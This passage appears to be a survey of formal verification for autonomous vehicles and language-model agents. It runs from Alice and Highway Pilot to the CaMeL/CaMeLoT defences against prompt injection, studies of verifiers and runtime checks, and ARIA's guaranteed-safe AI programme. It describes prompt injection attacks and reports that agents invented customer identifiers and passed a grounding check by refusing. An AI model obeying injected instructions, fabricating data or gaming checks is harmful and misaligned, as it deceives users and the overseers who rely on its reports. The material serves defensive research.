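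Because the second condition requires the brakes to be released while the car is still above a minimum speed, the proof does not cover emergency stops. Staying near the path prevents collisions only if the planner also keeps every path far enough from obstacles, which is harder when the obstacles are moving cars.

### Proving the parts separately

*Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System* (Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2008) reports that state-space explosion made it infeasible to model check all of Alice's software at once. The paper instead uses compositional verification, also known as assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part must meet its own guarantee under stated assumptions about the other parts, and a further proof shows that the other parts' guarantees imply those assumptions.

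Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, applies this to Alice's gears. One program, the path follower, orders gear changes, and other programs pass the orders to the transmission. The path follower must either have a correct record of the current gear or order full braking. Four requirements on the parts are enough to prove this:

1. The transmission program reports "completed" only if the van is in the gear that the order specified.
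2. The program in between passes on every order and reply unchanged.
3. The network eventually delivers every message.
4. The path follower brakes until a reply arrives, and also if the reply reports a failure. It sends no new order before then, and it updates its record only when an order is completed.

If every order has received a reply and the last reply was "completed", that reply must refer to the latest order, so the record matches the gear. In every other case, the path follower is braking. This argument doesn't require listing the joint states of the programs.

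This works only if someone has identified every assumption. Alice also had to obey emergency commands from DARPA to pause, resume or shut down, and its software read the latest command once per cycle. The model checker SPIN showed that this design was correct only if the software completed a cycle between any two commands, an assumption the team had not noticed. If "pause" and "resume" both arrived during one cycle, the software never processed the pause, and Alice did not stop. The team changed the program to store commands in a queue.

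Assumptions can also be circular. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two variables, *c* and *d*, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*.

Each of two processes guarantees that its own variable is always 0, assuming that the other's variable is always 0. Both guarantees hold, because whichever process changed its variable first would break its guarantee while its assumption was still true, and neither process does that.

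Now suppose each process guarantees that its variable eventually becomes 1, assuming that the other variable eventually does. Each process still meets its specification, but together they leave both variables at 0 forever. Similarly, if two cars at a crossroads each wait for the other to go first, neither ever moves. A liveness property is not violated at any particular moment, so a proof cannot work by showing that neither process could be the first to violate its guarantee. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe such mutual dependence as a known source of unsound proofs.

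The self-driving car Alice had trouble in the intersection because nobody had required its planner to produce only turns that the steering could follow at low speed. Mitra and colleagues concluded that verifying components alone is not enough, and that designers should specify exactly what each component's surroundings may do.

### A highway planner checked during development

Caltech's engineers could read the code of every program in Alice, but a model of traffic also has to include other drivers, who have no code to read and whose behaviour isn't guaranteed. König, Heinzemann and colleagues wrote such a model for Highway Pilot, an automated driving system under development at Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. Their 2024 study, *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, concerns the behaviour planner, which chooses manoeuvres such as braking or changing lanes.

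They checked more than 1,000 lines of C++ that decide when to move to a faster lane. For Remote Agent, a similar check had required weeks of modelling by hand. Here a program translated the C++ automatically, so developers could repeat the check as the code changed. The traffic model had these rules:

- The road has three straight lanes in one direction, and each step lasts one second.
- At every step, each other car chooses an acceleration between −8 and 6 metres per second squared. It may also begin a lane change or abandon one.
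- The planner has perfect information, and its car carries out every decision exactly.
- Other cars can't force a crash. The planner's car can always avoid one by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 metres per second squared.

The specification required that the planner's car never hit a car in front of it. The model checker nuXmv found two ways to violate this requirement.

The first arose because the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead and the nearest behind, in its own lane and in each neighbouring lane. In the counterexample, the nearest car ahead speeds up and pulls out of the lane while the car beyond it brakes hard. The planner responds to the nearer car by accelerating, and hits the other one. Tracking any fixed number of cars ahead would not solve the problem in general, because a longer row of cars could pull out in front of a stationary one, and the planner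 has to keep enough distance to brake even then.

In the second case, the planner signals a move into the middle lane, waits two steps and then changes lanes while a car from the far lane moves into the same space. The planner does not account for cars two lanes away. König and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary testing could have found both defects, though with considerably more effort.

The table gives approximate average run times on the real planner for bounded model checking and for an unbounded search, which can also prove that no crash is possible.

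| Other cars in the model | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 20 minutes | not reported |

The averages leave out runs that never finished, some of which the team stopped after weeks. The planner still contained the defects, so the times measure how long it took to find a crash, not to prove that there was none. König and colleagues did prove that there were no crashes for a corrected mock planner of about 100 lines, which they could publish because it did not contain the companies' code. They never learned anything new about the real planner by including more than two other cars.

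### Traffic models that permit too much or too little

A counterexample may depend on behavior that is impossible in real traffic, so König and colleagues replayed both crashes in a simulator with the complete driving software. Both crashes occurred there too.

They also point out that no simplified traffic model can guarantee both that the crashes it produces are possible and that the planners it is used to approve are safe. Some of the crashes will be impossible if the model allows behavior that real traffic doesn't, and the checker may approve a planner that would crash on a real road if the model leaves out behavior that real traffic does allow.

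Suppose a car following another at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The gap it needs depends on how hard the car in front can brake in the model.

| Hardest braking by the car in front | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 4 metres per second squared | 4 metres |
| 8 metres per second squared | 30 metres |
| Stops instantly | 86 metres |

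A planner that keeps a gap of 10 metres passes only under the first model, which misses a real danger because many cars can brake harder than it allows. A planner that keeps 40 metres fails only under the third, where the car ahead can stop instantly. No brakes can do that, but a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost at once, so someone has to decide whether the planner must allow for such collisions.

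König and colleagues preferred a model that permits too much behaviour to one that permits too little, because engineers can replay a counterexample and discard it if it is false. A proof gives them nothing to replay, so a danger missing from the model stays hidden. The model therefore allows much rougher lane changes than occur on real roads. But it also assumes perfect sensors, straight roads and one-second time steps, in which a fast car travels 35 metres. It therefore permits too much in some respects and too little in others, and König and colleagues say it is unclear what a proof in the model would mean for the real car.

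Without the rule against forced crashes, the checker could report collisions that no planner could avoid. These would hide useful results, because nuXmv keeps returning essentially the same counterexample until someone removes its cause. To get both crashes from one version of the planner, the team had to stop it from changing lanes in one run.

A vehicle can do some of the checking while it drives, using its sensors to supply part of the missing description. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) uses a model checker on a robot to plan around the obstacles its sensors currently detect, and presents this as a first step. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses the controller, which steers the vehicle along a chosen path, and notes that few projects have formally verified a controller's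 implementation in a practical driving system. Monitoring can reveal that traffic no longer matches the model, but the vehicle may then have little time to respond.

### Checking choices against beliefs

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, argue that nobody can model the real world precisely, and propose checking an autonomous system's choices instead of their effects. Their method applies to systems in which a separate program, called a rational agent, makes the high-level decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a statement the program has stored, such as "an object is approaching head-on", and may be false.

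The checker leaves the environment unrestricted and runs the agent's actual program with every possible combination of incoming information. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) changes the specification from G (not bad) to G B (not bad), where G means "always" and B means "the agent believes".

In one of their examples, an uncrewed aircraft must follow the aviation rule that two aircraft approaching head-on both turn right. The researchers verified that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. In another, a satellite must return to its path after a fuel leak pushes it away. A failed proof led them to a bug that could make the satellite try to go to two places at once if an order to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery.

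The method largely avoids the problem of impossible counterexamples, because faulty sensors can report almost anything and it makes sense to require a correct response to every combination of inputs. The method also makes assumptions easier to see. Dennis and colleagues object that a detailed environment model hides its assumptions in code, where users may never find them, so they prefer to add assumptions as separate formulas. They can prove, without assuming anything about its sensors, that a search robot leaves an area only if it believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. To prove that the area really is empty if the robot finds nobody, they must also assume that its sensors detect people reliably and its motors work.

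Fisher and colleagues also want to distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. Safety assessments of crewed aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to fly safely. When a rational agent takes the pilot's place, engineers can check this assumption.

The defects in the highway planner show what kind of error the method can miss. In the first crash, the planner had correct information about the nearest car, which was pulling away, and accelerating was a reasonable response. In the second, the middle lane appeared to be free. A rule against accelerating towards a car that the planner believes is braking, or entering a lane that it believes is occupied, would not have exposed either defect. Alice's obstacle-avoidance program likewise acted on correct information when it braked, since the van really had left its path.

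A stricter rule, such as one that forbids a lane change unless the planner has information about the lane beyond, could have exposed the second defect. But an engineer who thought of that rule would probably have corrected the planner already.

An agent can pass because its beliefs are poor. If the aircraft's program ignored its sensors, it would never believe that anything was approaching, so it would satisfy the rule about turning right. Fisher and colleagues recognise that somebody must separately analyse the beliefs' accuracy and reliability. For a car, this analysis has to cover what its sensors miss and what other drivers may do next, so it still needs an environment model.

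## Checking a language-model agent's plan before it runs

A language-model agent carries out a request by calling tools, which are programs that read email, book flights or send money. Nobody can write a full model of the agent's surroundings, since a message can come from anyone and contain anything. But some agents write their whole plan as a program before they act, and a model checker can examine that program. Gross and colleagues treated a language model as a policy by asking it for one action in each state, whereas in these agents the language model writes the policy, including its branches and loops.

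CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains instructions its user never gave. It divides the work between two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. The reading model extracts data such as names and dates from untrusted text, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies security rules to the call's arguments and allows or refuses the call.

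These rules apply to one call at a time, so they can't require the agent to close every ticket it opens. They also take effect only when the plan reaches a forbidden call, after the earlier calls have cost money and perhaps changed something. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before the first tool call.

### One plan and its counterexample

CaMeLoT uses an ordinary program, not a language model, to turn the Python plan into a transition system. Each tool call becomes a state. At an "if", the system can take either branch, and after each pass through a loop it can repeat the loop or exit. The program labels each state with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called, and how far each argument can be trusted. Values written into the plan are the most trusted, followed by parameters from the user's request, then the output of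 outside tools, and finally the output of the reading model. A value computed from several others gets the lowest trust level among them. The model checker nuXmv then checks the transition system against rules written in CTL, the branching-time logic used for the level crossing.

Nikolaou and colleagues follow a plan with three steps:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Have the reading model find Bob's email address in them.
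3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

The rule is AG (send message → recipient trusted). Without this rule, anyone who can post in the channel could influence where the message goes. The transition system has five states: a start, one state for each step, and an end. The address comes from the reading model, so the recipient in the third step is not trusted. nuXmv returns the path from the start to that step as a counterexample. The plan has no branches, so this is the only path to that step.

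CaMeLoT translates the counterexample into plain language and sends it to the planning model, along with the broken rule and some general advice on repairs. The planning model writes a new plan, and nuXmv checks it. This repeats until a plan passes or the process reaches its attempt limit. If the user's request contains Bob's address, the planning model can copy it into the plan, where it counts as trusted, and the new plan passes. But an address the planning model made up would also count as trusted, because the label depends only on where the value appears.

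### Rules about the whole plan

Other rules concern the order of steps or what must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven for an agent that responds to alerts about possible break-ins and can isolate a computer from the network. Three of them are:

- AG (isolate computer → approval already requested)
- AG (create ticket → AF (resolve or escalate))
- AG (scan attachments → AX not isolate computer), which forbids isolating the computer in the very next step

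Nikolaou and colleagues took one safe plan and made seven unsafe versions by hand, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL, which only tracked untrusted data, caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. In a second test, a language model wrote the plans, and some requests included an instruction to skip a required step. CaMeLoT caught the unsafe plan in all four cases, and CaMeL caught none.

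Before execution, CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for the tools in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. Most of the other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still checks each call in a plan that CaMeLoT has accepted.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. Both systems passed the same 42 tasks and blocked the same 17. Another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, though it broke no security rule. CaMeLoT alone passed nine of the remaining 16, and CaMeL alone passed the other seven. The test contained no prompt injections and left out the repair step for broken rules, so it shows how far the two systems agree and how often they block ordinary requests, but not how well they protect against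 attacks.

### What the transition system leaves out

CaMeLoT's model contains the plan's control flow but not the effects of the tools. The approval rule is satisfied once the agent has requested approval. In the plan that Nikolaou and colleagues use as their safe example, the next step after the request isolates the computer, so if approval is denied, only the approval tool or a check at run time can stop the plan. A ticket also counts as resolved once the plan calls the tool that resolves tickets, even if the call fails. The rules don't check most values, so a plan that confirmed a problem on one computer and isolated another would satisfy the rule requiring confirmation before isolation. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest describing what each tool requires and guarantees, but leave this to future work.

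The model also leaves out the conditions on branches. Suppose a plan requests approval if a computer is important, and later isolates the computer if it is important. The model treats the two checks as independent, so it allows four courses where the real plan has two. One of the extra courses isolates the computer without approval, so CaMeLoT rejects a safe plan. Nikolaou and colleagues accept such false alarms because attempting a repair is better than running a bad plan halfway. Loops can also cause false alarms. If the model allows a loop to repeat forever, a liveness rule that something eventually happens after the loop will fail unless a fairness condition excludes endless repetition.

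As in abstraction refinement, the extra courses can also hide violations of rules that require something to remain possible. Some of the rules CaMeLoT can derive from a user's request are of this kind. In one example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change a password if anything looks suspicious. The derived rule is AG (get transactions → EF update password). A plan would pass this check even if its condition for changing the password could never be true, because the model ignores the condition.

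The method also needs a finished plan, and an agent that chooses each step in response to what it finds has no complete plan to check in advance. Most deployed agents work this way, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies.

### Translating words into a specification

Users and managers write their requirements in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to translate them into formulas. In CaMeLoT, a language model can help by picking a form from a fixed list, such as "*b* only after *a*", and filling in the names of tools. An ordinary program then rejects unknown names and produces the CTL formula, so the model never writes CTL itself.

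When language models wrote CTL directly, only 28 per cent of GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were well formed and used existing names, compared with all but one of Claude Haiku 4.5's 494. With the fixed forms, every formula met both conditions, though such a formula can still have the wrong meaning. To test meaning, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the actions that the derived rules required with those in AgentDojo's known solutions, counting only actions that change something. The two sets matched exactly on 85 of the 97 tasks. This comparison doesn't show whether the rules got the order or the arguments right.

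Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave the language model a larger role. The language model translated a description of a situation, a goal and a plan into a model and an LTL formula for the checker NuSMV. The formula had the form F goal, meaning that the plan eventually reaches the goal. They tested the method on a simplified version of PlanBench, in which the only task is to judge whether a plan is valid. The table compares this method with asking the language model directly for a verdict. F1 combines the share of accepted plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that are accepted.

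| Language model | Method | Accuracy | F1 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation, then NuSMV | 52.1% | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 80.4% | 80.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Translation, then NuSMV | 95.9% | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0% |

The accuracy and F1 figures leave out plans for which the translation produced no verdict. If these counted as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV would fall to about 89 per cent. Both language models were more accurate when they judged plans directly, and GPT-5 took about a third of the time. The advantage of a formal model is that a person can inspect it. This matters because some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do, so NuSMV's proof applied to a different plan. CaMeLoT avoids this particular error because an ordinary program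 translates the plan.

Dantas and colleagues regard translation as the main bottleneck, and cite a finding that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested translation into PDDL, the standard language for describing tasks to planning programs. GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2 per cent after training on the task. The only other language models tested were o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2, and all five are now more than two years old.

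The study's method is still useful. Zuo and colleagues turned each translation and a correct one into graphs, then tested whether renaming the objects could make the graphs match. A program could read 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations, and a planner could solve the tasks described by 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task. For example, if block 2 is on block 3 and the user wants block 3 on block 2, a translation that gives the current arrangement as the goal is wrong, but a program can read it and a planner can solve it by doing nothing.

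Many of the errors occurred because the language models declared types for objects although the description they had received did not use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. The study also tested descriptions of planning tasks, not safety rules in temporal logic, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a translated safety rule would be wrong.

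Language models make fewer errors when they have less to translate. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models from 2025 a finished description of the available actions and objects, and asked them to translate only the goal. The models were correct on 92 to 96 per cent of 90 goals. Half of the goals could not be expressed using that description, and the right response was to say so, but each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45. A planner given such a goal may find a plan for something the user did not ask for.

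When the translation also has to include the starting situation, a planner's ability to solve it is still weak evidence that the translation is right. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) checked each translation with a syntax check, a planner, a plan validator and a language model acting as critic, and allowed up to two repairs. Accepted translations still often differed from the reference version, especially in tasks with times and quantities. The same was true of the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In some domains, Rosa and colleagues could compare only the form of the two versions, so some differences may be harmless.

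### After a verifier blocks an action

Agents that choose their steps as they go need a check on each action. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how such checks affect the whole task. Their agents served simulated airline and shop customers in τ-bench, a benchmark with written rules about matters such as confirming a customer's identity. A verifier examined each proposed action and could send it back for revision up to three times. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, rather than a model checker.

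The best-known result is that the verifier intercepted 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of tasks succeeded without a violation. The 94 per cent figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The table shows how many tasks succeeded with no verifier and with a verifier that had the written rules in its instructions. "Safe" means that the task succeeded and the agent broke no rule.

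| Language model and setting | Success, no verifier | Safe, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates. The rate was never lower with a verifier than without one, although Dantas and colleagues summarise the finding as enforcement reducing safe success. The "tax" is easier to see in the computation, as agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

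Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. When a customer did not provide the details needed to find an account, the agent sometimes invented them. Sah and colleagues found that a verifier that only reads text has trouble establishing where an identifier came from. They counted violations separately by running a fixed program on the logs, so the verifier's interception rate and the number of violations need not measure the same thing.

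One proposal is to have a program reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. CaMeLoT's labels could support such a rule, but its current rule about trusted recipients would not be enough, because a made-up value written into the plan counts as trusted.

The agents also recovered badly from rejections. After the verifier or the tools rejected something, only 6 to 26 per cent of tasks succeeded. More retries would have helped little, because over 95 per cent of the verifier's rejections were not followed by another in the same turn, and agents that reached the limit of three kept making the same mistake. Both language models were small for 2026, and larger ones may recover much better.

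Agent-C, another system discussed by Dantas and colleagues, also enforces temporal rules, but it generates a permitted action in place of a forbidden one instead of only refusing. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task success rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, which suggests that agents can follow the rules without completing fewer tasks. The two studies used different language models, so the comparison doesn't prove that replacing actions made the difference.

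Evidence in this area is generally thin. Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims on GRADE, a scale developed for medical evidence. Seven received the lowest grade, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The seven include the verifier tax and the 24.8 to 34.2 per cent for translation, each of which rests on a single benchmark. The review also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and when three authors later screened a repeated search, they found ten eligible papers that the first search should have included.

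### Checking recorded runs

A run that has already happened is a single finite path, so a program can check it against a temporal rule without a model of anything else. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do this with a version of LTL for finite runs that can also refer to data, as in "every file that the agent opens, it eventually closes". Each rule has a weight, and the score is

1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

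If three rules have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the agent breaks only the rule with weight 1, the score is 1 − 1/6, about 0.83. A plan can score high despite one serious violation, so the score doesn't replace a list of the broken rules.

The program can also enforce the same rules while an agent works. Before each tool call, the program adds the proposed call to the record so far and blocks the call if it would definitely break a rule. This works for safety properties such as "no payment before the identity check". The program has to wait until the end of the run to check a liveness property, such as the one about closing files.

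Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on artificial tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls in a prescribed order. Runs that broke the rules often still produced correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 per cent of runs but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher average score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.87 against 0.74, but was right in only 43 per cent of runs. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, raised the average score for five of the seven models. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of one rule, lowered the average score for three.

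The score can also serve as a reward in training. After a small model was trained on simpler tasks, its share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13 to 57 per cent, and its average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. One benchmark task, with nested loops and branches, remained at zero.

Another rule required every name in an answer to have appeared in an earlier tool result. Elkoussy and Perez tested it on questions about program code. The rule catches answers that a language model gives from memory, but a refusal passes because it contains no names. When the models were told to answer only from what they had found, most of the improvement for the two larger models came from refusals.

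Elkoussy and Perez also warn that blocking a call or ending a run partway can itself do harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking and the program then blocks the new one, the customer has no booking. A check before the run avoids this when the plan shows the violation, but a rule that depends on what a tool returns may still stop the agent between the two steps.

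## Proposals to verify AI policies against a model of the world

CaMeLoT's transition system records which tools an agent calls, but not what the tools do to the world. Some researchers want to model those effects too. They propose that an AI system supply a proof of safety with any policy it recommends, and that a program check the proof against a mathematical model of the policy's surroundings before anyone uses the policy.

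David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as "davidad", outlined such a proposal in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an open agency as one that keeps planning, deciding, carrying out and auditing as separate roles instead of merging them into one opaque process, though a single very capable model could fill several of them. Dalrymple's plan relied on untested hypotheses, including that people could understand a sufficiently detailed world model and that a model checker could establish bounds on a policy's behaviour, with AI speeding up the check but unable to affect its correctness. A follow-up, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, concentrated on the modelling and left model checking to parallel projects.

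In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the approach a general definition. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen, or how likely it may be
- a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model

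A model checker's result has the same form, but here the environment may be a power grid or an epidemic. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues say that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, though it need not be complete. Where feasible, they say, it should also allow for more outcomes than can really happen. Deciding which effects matter already takes considerable knowledge of the world.

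### From a proposed policy to a deployed one

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned the idea into a programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He calls the workflow a "gatekeeper". Suppose an AI system is to manage a warehouse's stock of a medicine. The workflow would run roughly like this:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of suppliers, deliveries and demand, with help from AI. People review every change to it, as programmers review code.
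2. The people affected decide what risk is acceptable, and AI helps them write the decision as a formal specification, such as "the probability that the stock ever runs out is at most 1 in a million".
3. A training program produces a policy that performs well and is also easy to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the policy meets the specification in the model, and writes the proof down as a certificate.
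5. A small checking program, which people have formally verified, tests the certificate. If the proof fails, any counterexample goes back into training.
6. People weigh the guarantee against the expected benefits and decide whether to use the policy.
7. Once the policy is running, a monitor compares what happens with what the model permits.

The checker catches mistakes that AI systems make in the third and fourth steps, but the first two steps have no such safeguard. If the AI leaves a danger out of the model and the reviewers miss it, every later step can succeed without removing the danger. Dalrymple would therefore limit the AI systems that help with modelling to roughly human-level ability, but allow far more capable ones to search for policies and proofs.

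He contrasts this with the usual safety evaluations, which ask an AI model a finite set of questions and, like other tests, give little confidence about cases outside that set. The gatekeeper instead requires a bound on risk for every starting condition in a family that may be infinite.

### Why checking a certificate can be easier than finding one

Suppose the proposed policy makes the stock rise by one pallet each day with probability 2/3 and fall by one with probability 1/3, independently of other days. The warehouse starts with 20 pallets and has unlimited space. Simulation is a poor way to find the chance of ever running out, because the event is rare and no simulated run lasts forever.

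A certificate can be a formula that gives each stock level *n* a danger score. Here the formula is V(*n*) = (1/2)ⁿ, and the checker tests two conditions:

1. The score is never negative, and it is 1 when the stock is empty.
2. From any other level, the average score on the next day is no higher than today's. The average is 2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1/3 + 2/3) × (1/2)ⁿ = (1/2)ⁿ.

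If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. With 20 pallets, the starting value is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the policy meets the specification.

Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. It bounds a probability in much the same way that an inductive invariant proves a certainty, and one line of algebra covers infinitely many stock levels and runs of unlimited length. Finding the formula is harder. The guess (1/3)ⁿ fails the second condition, while (3/5)ⁿ passes but proves only that the risk is below about 1 in 27,000. For a neural network that reacts to hundreds of quantities, nobody could write the formula by hand, but a second network can represent it, as in the neural certificates for hardware. Checking such a certificate can still take a lot of computation. Mirco Giacobbe, who helped develop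 the hardware certificates, leads a project on supermartingales for ARIA.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has funded and changed

ARIA's programme has a budget of £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027, according to Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became the programme's technical adviser.

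ARIA first funded 22 theory projects to define languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and certificates. The intended result was one dissertation-length definition. By August 2026, 15 of the projects were active and seven had closed. A further call in 2025 offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

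Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025. Two of them were led from Oxford, and University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced the awards. Another team, from the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

ARIA then changed the plan twice. It had set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needs. Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed because, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains, he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of these abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to the platform. It later cancelled the second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said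 rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

By November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Additional teams recruited through a rolling call work in eight-week sprints, and a central "red team" attacks what they build (ARIA).

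ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the world. But the new targets are much easier to model than a supply chain. A program's environment is largely a processor, an operating system and incoming messages, and a proof can cover every possible message. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. For now, the programme has postponed the demonstration that would best answer its critics, an AI controller running part of the physical economy under a proved bound on risk.

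### Objections to the world model

The usual objection is that nobody has an adequate model of people, living bodies or institutions. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, first circulated in 2016, lists environment modelling among the main obstacles to verifying AI. A designer may not know which variables belong in the model, let alone how they behave, and human behaviour is especially hard to capture. Seshia evidently sees this as a problem to work on, since he later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Andrew Dickson is more pessimistic, arguing in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to describe in the detail a strong proof would need, and that AI is unlikely to change this soon.

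Part of the reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Dalrymple wants the model to use probabilities where people know the odds and a range of possibilities where they don't, with a proof that must hold for every possibility in the range. Robust shields treat uncertain probabilities the same way.

The warehouse's records might show only that the daily probability of a rise is between 0.60 and 0.70. In the worst case, 0.60, the chance of running out is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300, which is over 300 times the earlier figure. Starting with 35 pallets would bring the chance back below 1 in a million, so the uncertainty requires 15 extra pallets. If the range reached down to 0.50, no starting stock would be enough.

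A range like this covers only the kinds of error the modellers thought of. The model also treats each day as independent, and gives 20 falls in a row a probability of about 1 in 3.5 billion. If the only factory that makes the medicine burns down, 20 falls in a row become very likely, and no value between 0.60 and 0.70 represents that event.

Dalrymple's other reply is to begin with narrow domains. His criteria for an early application include a solid scientific understanding of the phenomenon, adequate measurements, and outcomes that aren't too sensitive to starting conditions. The problem should be difficult because the system has many parts. Electricity grids meet these criteria fairly well. Epidemics and research planning, also on his list of possible applications, meet them much less well because so much depends on how people react. For models of epidemics, ecosystems or economies, Ammann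 suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

AI systems could also learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods that measure how far a simplified model differs from the original. The accuracy of these measurements depends on the experience used to make them. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use, since errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

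### Specifying harm

Dalrymple's example of a specification for harm compares two runs of the world model under the same unknown circumstances, one with the AI controller and one with a controller that does nothing. The probability that somebody suffers harm in the first run but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

Under this comparison, accidents that would have happened anyway don't count against the controller. Oddly, though, a controller that does nothing always passes, like the level-crossing gate that never rises. A controller can also fail even if it greatly reduces harm. Suppose a shortage would harm somebody in 1 per cent of circumstances without the AI. The AI prevents all of these cases, but in 1 of 5,000 other circumstances it diverts a delivery and harms a patient who would have been fine. Harm becomes 50 times rarer, yet the controller fails because 1 in 5,000 is above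 the limit of 1 in 10,000. Some people would call that verdict absurd, but others would accept it on the ground that an automatic system shouldn't harm one patient to save others.

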